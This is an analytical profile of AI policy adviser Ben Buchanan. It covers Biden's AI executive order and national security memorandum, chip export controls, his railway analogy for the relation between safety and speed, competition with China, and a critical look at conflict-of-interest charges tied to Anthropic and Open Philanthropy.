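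The main threshold was high. A company with 25,000 A100s, about as many chips as OpenAI used for GPT-4, would need about five months to reach 10²⁶ operations, even if the chips ran constantly at their full combined theoretical speed of 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Real training runs are less efficient and would take longer.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order did not limit what companies could build. Much of the rest of it dealt with AI in areas such as healthcare, housing and hiring, where Buchanan's rule was that anything illegal without AI was also illegal with it.

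The order also led to the AI Safety Institute, which the administration placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards but does not regulate. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on the order at the White House, became its first director. Its staff wrote guidance on topics such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test models before release. Buchanan told CSIS that the companies knew a great deal about AI but often lacked expertise in biology, which the government had.

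### The National Security Memorandum

The order also called for a National Security Memorandum on AI. Buchanan's team had until late July 2024 to deliver it, and Biden signed it in October. The memorandum responded to a problem Buchanan often described. The Pentagon had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, spacecraft, radar and the internet, so officials understood these technologies and could influence them. Private companies paid for frontier AI, so the government lacked that understanding and influence.

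Defence officials had used AI for decades, but mostly systems trained for one task. The memorandum called for a shift "within AI" to general-purpose models. Buchanan wanted agencies to adopt new commercial models quickly, including on classified networks, and to change how they worked to make use of them. He told ChinaTalk that for nearly all his time in the White House he could not use such tools on government computers, even unclassified ones. As a warning, he cited the tank, which Britain and France developed in the First World War and Germany used to defeat France in 1940.

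President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. Buchanan had predicted a month earlier far more continuity than change. He was right about much of the national security work, as the new administration kept the chip controls and supported tighter limits on chipmaking equipment. It also kept the Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he did not know what had become of the memorandum.

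### Railways and the price of safety

At the CSIS event in December 2024, Allen mentioned a speaker who thought the executive order and the memorandum read like the work of two different administrations, one cautious and one in a hurry. Buchanan answered that the same people had written both, and that "you can go faster when you go safer". He gave the example of early railways, which had many accidents until companies and the government worked together on safety standards. Accidents then fell and trains ran faster. He said aviation had followed the same path, and that such standards were usually non-regulatory, as the administration's had been.

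Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it hindered AI innovation. Some opponents also argued that the president was stretching a law meant for defence production to demand information from software companies. Buchanan said the reporting burden was tiny, and told ChinaTalk that one chief executive had put it at about one employee's working day a year. If that estimate is typical, the reporting rule can hardly have slowed anyone down. The complaint about legal authority is stronger. Buchanan said in 2024 that the administration was using its powers to the full and would eventually need Congress. Because Congress never passed a law, Trump could end the requirement without its approval.

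Buchanan also goes too far in describing the policy as free of regulation. The Safety Institute's tests were voluntary, but the order compelled companies to report. In an earlier interview with The Cipher Brief, he himself included the reporting requirement when describing how the government regulated AI.

The history of railways supports the first half of his argument. On early freight trains, men climbed along the roofs of the cars to turn the brakes by hand, so a heavy train needed a long distance to stop and could not safely go fast. Air brakes let the driver stop the whole train from the engine, which made higher speeds practical. The link is less direct in AI, where a developer can build a more powerful model without being able to control it any better. Safety tests are more likely to speed up the use of AI than its development, by giving a hospital or an army reason to trust it. Common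 standards may also spare companies from meeting different rules in every state and country, a benefit that Buchanan stressed.

The same history counts against his preference for voluntary rules. George Westinghouse patented his air brake in 1869, but American freight railways were slow to fit it. They constantly exchanged cars, so a company that paid for new brakes gained little while its trains were full of other companies' cars that lacked them. In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required air brakes and automatic couplers on trains that crossed state lines. AI companies face a similar problem if careful testing delays one company's model while a rival releases its own untested. The compulsory reporting in Biden's order addressed part of that problem because it applied to every company above the threshold, whether or not it had made any promises.

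## Johns Hopkins, a new book and the dispute over his independence

Buchanan was on leave from Georgetown while he worked in the White House. In 2025 he moved to the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington as Dmitri Alperovitch Assistant Professor, a post named after a co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. Thomas Rid, who had supervised his doctorate, was already teaching there. Buchanan teaches a weekly two-and-a-half-hour seminar. In the March 2026 Practical AI podcast episode *AI policy and the battle for computing power*, he said that his graduate students know more than Congress does. He tells students who want to influence policy to learn how the technology works.

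He also advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He disclosed this to ChinaTalk and in an article for Foreign Affairs, both in late 2025. He did not say in either place whether Anthropic pays him.

### Artificial general intelligence and the contest with China

In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), New York Times podcast host Ezra Klein interviewed Buchanan about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task. Klein had been hearing that AGI was only a couple of years away. They discussed competition with China, national security risks and job losses. Buchanan wanted the government to prepare for all of these and to work with other countries.

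Later that year he told ChinaTalk that progress in AI was, if anything, speeding up. His best evidence was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms. He said it had improved matrix multiplication, a basic operation in AI training, by 23 per cent. To him, this showed that AI was beginning to speed up the creation of better AI. The improvement applied to one operation in training Google's Gemini models and cut their total training time by about 1 per cent, so AlphaEvolve was a real but small example of the feedback he described.

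Buchanan expected very powerful systems but said he would never advise a country to "bank its entire future on superintelligence". He thought the United States could build the best models and still fall behind China if its armed forces and spy agencies were slow to use them. He therefore separates adoption by the military and spy agencies from the contests to build the best models and to spread them around the world.

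He often illustrates the danger with the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany used better. The 1940 campaign supports his point. France and Britain together had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour. But the French spread many of theirs among infantry units, and few had radios. Germany concentrated its tanks in divisions that could move and communicate together, which outweighed its smaller numbers. The United States could waste its lead in chips in the same way.

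The comparison is less useful for deciding how fast to move. Commanders could learn what a tank would do by driving it on a training ground, but an AI model can work well in tests and then fail in a situation nobody tried. Buchanan accepts that agencies making life-and-death decisions should go somewhat more slowly than a start-up. He also told Practical AI that he tries to avoid analogies, because officials need to understand AI on its own terms.

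He wants a senior figure to build AI into military operations, as Admiral Hyman Rickover did with nuclear power in the US Navy. He worried that the government was losing the people who could help, such as Vinh Nguyen, the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, whom the Trump administration had forced out.

In January 2026, the Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy* raised the question of whether "race" was the right word for competition with China. Two months later, Buchanan told Practical AI that an arms race could lead both countries to neglect safety. He wanted democracies to build a large enough lead that they could give up some of it to be careful.

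The problem with this plan is that China also decides how hard to race. If Beijing sees the American lead as a threat, it has more reason to hurry, which is the security dilemma Buchanan described in his first book. His plan would work best if the lead were too large for China to close by hurrying, and a lead of several months is hardly that large. Buchanan also wants the United States to talk to Beijing. He pointed out that China had co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on AI, and that about 58 countries had joined an American declaration on the military use of AI. But he thought the United States was losing the ability to talk to both its rivals and its friends.

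### A forecast about software flaws

Buchanan, whose original subject was hacking, also told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that machines would get steadily better at finding flaws in software, though he would not say how fast. Google's Big Sleep system had already found significant zero-days, but he said there was "a long way to go".

By March 2026 Anthropic had used AI to find more than 500 flaws, according to Practical AI. Buchanan was right about where AI was heading, but he soon looked too cautious about how far it would go.

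He expected the technology to favour defenders eventually, because developers could check their code before releasing it, but only after a "substantial transition period". The number of flaws found cannot show how that period will go, because finding a flaw protects people only once the software's maker has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Until then, an attacker with a similar system may find the same flaw. Buchanan has long complained that too few organisations take even basic precautions, which suggests that many will be slow to install fixes.

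He also saw signs that AI could carry out intrusions as well as prepare them. Anthropic had reported that hackers it linked to China had automated important parts of an operation. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he advised the company but had played no part in the report. He has been sceptical about the industry's products, and said in *Side-Channel with Professor Ben Buchanan*, in the school's student newspaper, The SAIS Observer, that people should judge AI security companies by their results and not by "marketing hype".

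### A bargain between government and AI companies

Buchanan wrote his Foreign Affairs article, *The AI Grand Bargain*, with Tantum "Teddy" Collins, who had commented on the 2017 primer and worked at the NSC from 2023 to 2025. Buchanan and Collins (2025) argued that American companies could not keep their lead without more government help.

Electricity was their most urgent example. Anthropic had estimated that the United States would need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028. The country had added almost no net capacity between 2005 and 2020, and then more than 100 gigawatts after Biden took office. China was producing over twice as much electricity as the United States and in some months had installed more than 90 gigawatts of clean capacity. Buchanan and Collins warned that if American companies could not get enough power at home, they might build their data centres in the Gulf, where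 a foreign government could switch them off.

The companies also needed foreign scientists and protection from spies. About 70 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad, yet the Trump administration had announced a $100,000 fee for the visas skilled workers most often use. Spies had a strong reason to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a country that obtained them would avoid the cost of training. Buchanan and Collins wanted the government to share intelligence about hacking attempts and help companies vet foreign recruits.

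In return, companies would help officials understand AI and use it in defence and intelligence. Those that worked on national security would have to meet strict security standards. Companies would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, test their models.

The companies would gain more from these terms, at least at first, because power, visas and protection have clear commercial value, while the testing would remain voluntary. Buchanan and Collins admitted that grand bargains "often work better as tag lines than as policy", and expected the two sides to renegotiate constantly.

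Buchanan and Collins went further on regulation than Buchanan had in office. In 2024 he had described the standards that made railways safer as mostly non-regulatory, but the article credited government requirements for air brakes and couplings. They also wrote that if one person could use AI to cause a catastrophe, the government would have to consider sweeping rules, even if these slowed innovation. That is an important exception to Buchanan's view that safety helps speed.

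A dispute in early 2026 showed how hard such a bargain would be to keep. Anthropic wanted to restrict the military use of its models, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. When Practical AI's host raised the dispute, Buchanan declined to discuss it and talked instead about the National Security Memorandum, in which Biden had told agencies to adopt AI quickly but set limits on its use. Later in the interview he mentioned that he advised American AI and cybersecurity companies, without naming Anthropic.

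### The Bitter Struggle

Crown listed the pair's book, *The Bitter Struggle: Superintelligence, Superpowers, and the Fate of the World*, for 10 November 2026. According to the publisher's summary, Buchanan and Collins (2026) argue that humanity may soon build AI that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task, and that democracies must not let autocracies lead. They think a million chips can matter more than a million troops. They also repeat Buchanan's warning that invention is only the beginning, and say that democracies are so far failing to put AI to use.

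In the new book, the struggle of the title takes place mostly inside democracies, which AI will force to choose between security and liberty, speed and caution, and power and principle. Buchanan and Imbrie had argued in *The New Fire* that democracies could use AI well and keep their values. The new book seems to put more emphasis on the sacrifices this will require.

The choice between speed and caution is hard to reconcile with Buchanan's usual position. He told Practical AI in March 2026 that people too often treat speed and safety as opposites, and again cited the railways. Both views can be right over different periods. Railways became faster and safer over several decades, but a company that stops to test a model loses time that week. If, as Crown writes in its summary, the next few years may decide the next few decades, that lost time matters a great deal.

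Buchanan and Collins also conclude that democracies have every advantage they need "except, perhaps, the conviction to act". In their Foreign Affairs article, they had written that the United States was short of electricity and driving away foreign scientists. They had also written that it had the technology and industry to build enough power plants, so they presumably mean that the government could solve both problems if it chose to.

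Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he wanted to reach ordinary readers, because citizens of a democracy need to take part in decisions about AI. Crown promotes the book partly by highlighting his access to power, including meetings where the heads of AI companies privately warned about their own products. Critics have questioned his independence because of his closeness to such companies and to the people who fund AI research.

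### What would make an adviser less independent

A legal conflict of interest depends on money. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal officials to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that affects their own finances. The law also counts the finances of certain others, including a spouse, an employer and anyone with whom the official is negotiating a job, so an investigator would look for shares, salaries and job offers.

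The law does not forbid an official from sharing a company's beliefs. Both may support the same policy because the same evidence has convinced them. Comparing what each said, and when, can help show whether the official held the view independently.

A donor can also influence who gets hired without giving anyone an order. The donor pays for some research careers and not others, which affects who has the right expertise when a government needs staff. Everyone involved may be honest and follow the rules. Measuring this influence would require knowing whom the government would have hired if the money had gone elsewhere.

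### Buchanan's case

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) drew on records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. He brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

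CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House.

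These facts do not amount to a legal conflict of interest. Section 208 covers people on loan from a university, so Buchanan would have had to stay out of a decision about a federal grant to Georgetown, for example. But it does not cover the private investments of a donor to the official's employer. Because of the reimbursements, taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy paid for his work under this arrangement. The Washington Examiner did not report that he owned shares in an AI company.

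Beliefs that Buchanan shared with Anthropic's founders explain his support for chip controls better than the company's interests do. He argued for withholding chips from China in the summer of 2020, before Anthropic existed. He based his view of computing power partly on the scaling laws paper, several of whose authors later founded the company, so he and they started from the same evidence. Anthropic benefits from the export controls because they hold back Chinese competitors, and in 2025 it asked the Trump administration to keep them. But the overlap between its interests and Buchanan's policy doesn't show that either caused the other.

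The Washington Examiner added that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". This is misleading. In May 2025 the administration withdrew the AI diffusion rule, which Biden's Commerce Department had issued that January to limit how many advanced chips most countries could buy. It did not withdraw the 2022 and 2023 controls on chip sales to China, although it later allowed some sales those controls would have blocked.

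The case that the donor influenced hiring is stronger. Open Philanthropy paid for most of CSET, and the centre's founder then recruited from it for the White House. Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, who worked with Buchanan on the chip controls, had also been at CSET. But Buchanan owed less to Open Philanthropy than this suggests. He had joined Georgetown's faculty before CSET opened, and the Hewlett Foundation had paid to start his CyberAI Project, so the White House might well have wanted him even without Open Philanthropy's funding.

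The Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Such funding can still give rich people's preferences more weight in government. Without Open Philanthropy's money, fewer people might have been ready to write chip controls in 2021, and the controls might have come later or been weaker.

### The charges by Cruz and Sacks

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, made a stronger claim in letters to federal agencies in 2024, writing that AI fellows hired under the Act might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders". He named Moskovitz and accused large AI companies of using the Biden administration to weaken their competitors.

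Cruz had a reasonable concern about who was supplying the government's experts. His claim about competition fits Buchanan's main policies less well. The chip controls cost Nvidia sales in China and did not restrict American start-ups. The reporting rule in Biden's executive order applied only to extremely large models, which few small companies could afford to train.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts. This is a good answer to an accusation of corruption or of taking orders from a donor, and the newspaper's documents do not contradict it. But it does not address how donors may have influenced the choice of experts, a problem no individual official can solve by obeying the rules.

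David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked Biden's AI staff in a post on X on 1 March 2026, two days after Trump's order against Anthropic. He said they had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the Biden administration ended. He also endorsed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2024 claim that Biden officials wanted to leave AI to two or three large companies under government control. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, reproduced the post.

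The Daily Beast reported in *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* that Anthropic's staff included Chhabra, Elizabeth Kelly of the AI Safety Institute and Benjamin Merkel, who had handled relations with the Senate. It described Buchanan, whose main post is at Johns Hopkins, only as an adviser to the company.

The later jobs do not show that anyone favoured Anthropic while in office. Former officials may prefer to work for a company that shares their views. Negotiating a job with Anthropic while working on a matter that affected its finances would have been a legal problem, but Sacks's post contained no evidence that any of them had done so.

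Buchanan's independence is more open to question now than it was in 2021, because he advises Anthropic, which would benefit from policies he recommends. In their Foreign Affairs article, he and Collins used the company's own estimate to argue for more electricity, and they properly disclosed his advising role right beside that figure. Moskovitz went further in 2025 and transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Buchanan has kept his tie and disclosed it. Readers can allow for that interest, but they cannot judge how strong it is without knowing the terms of his role.
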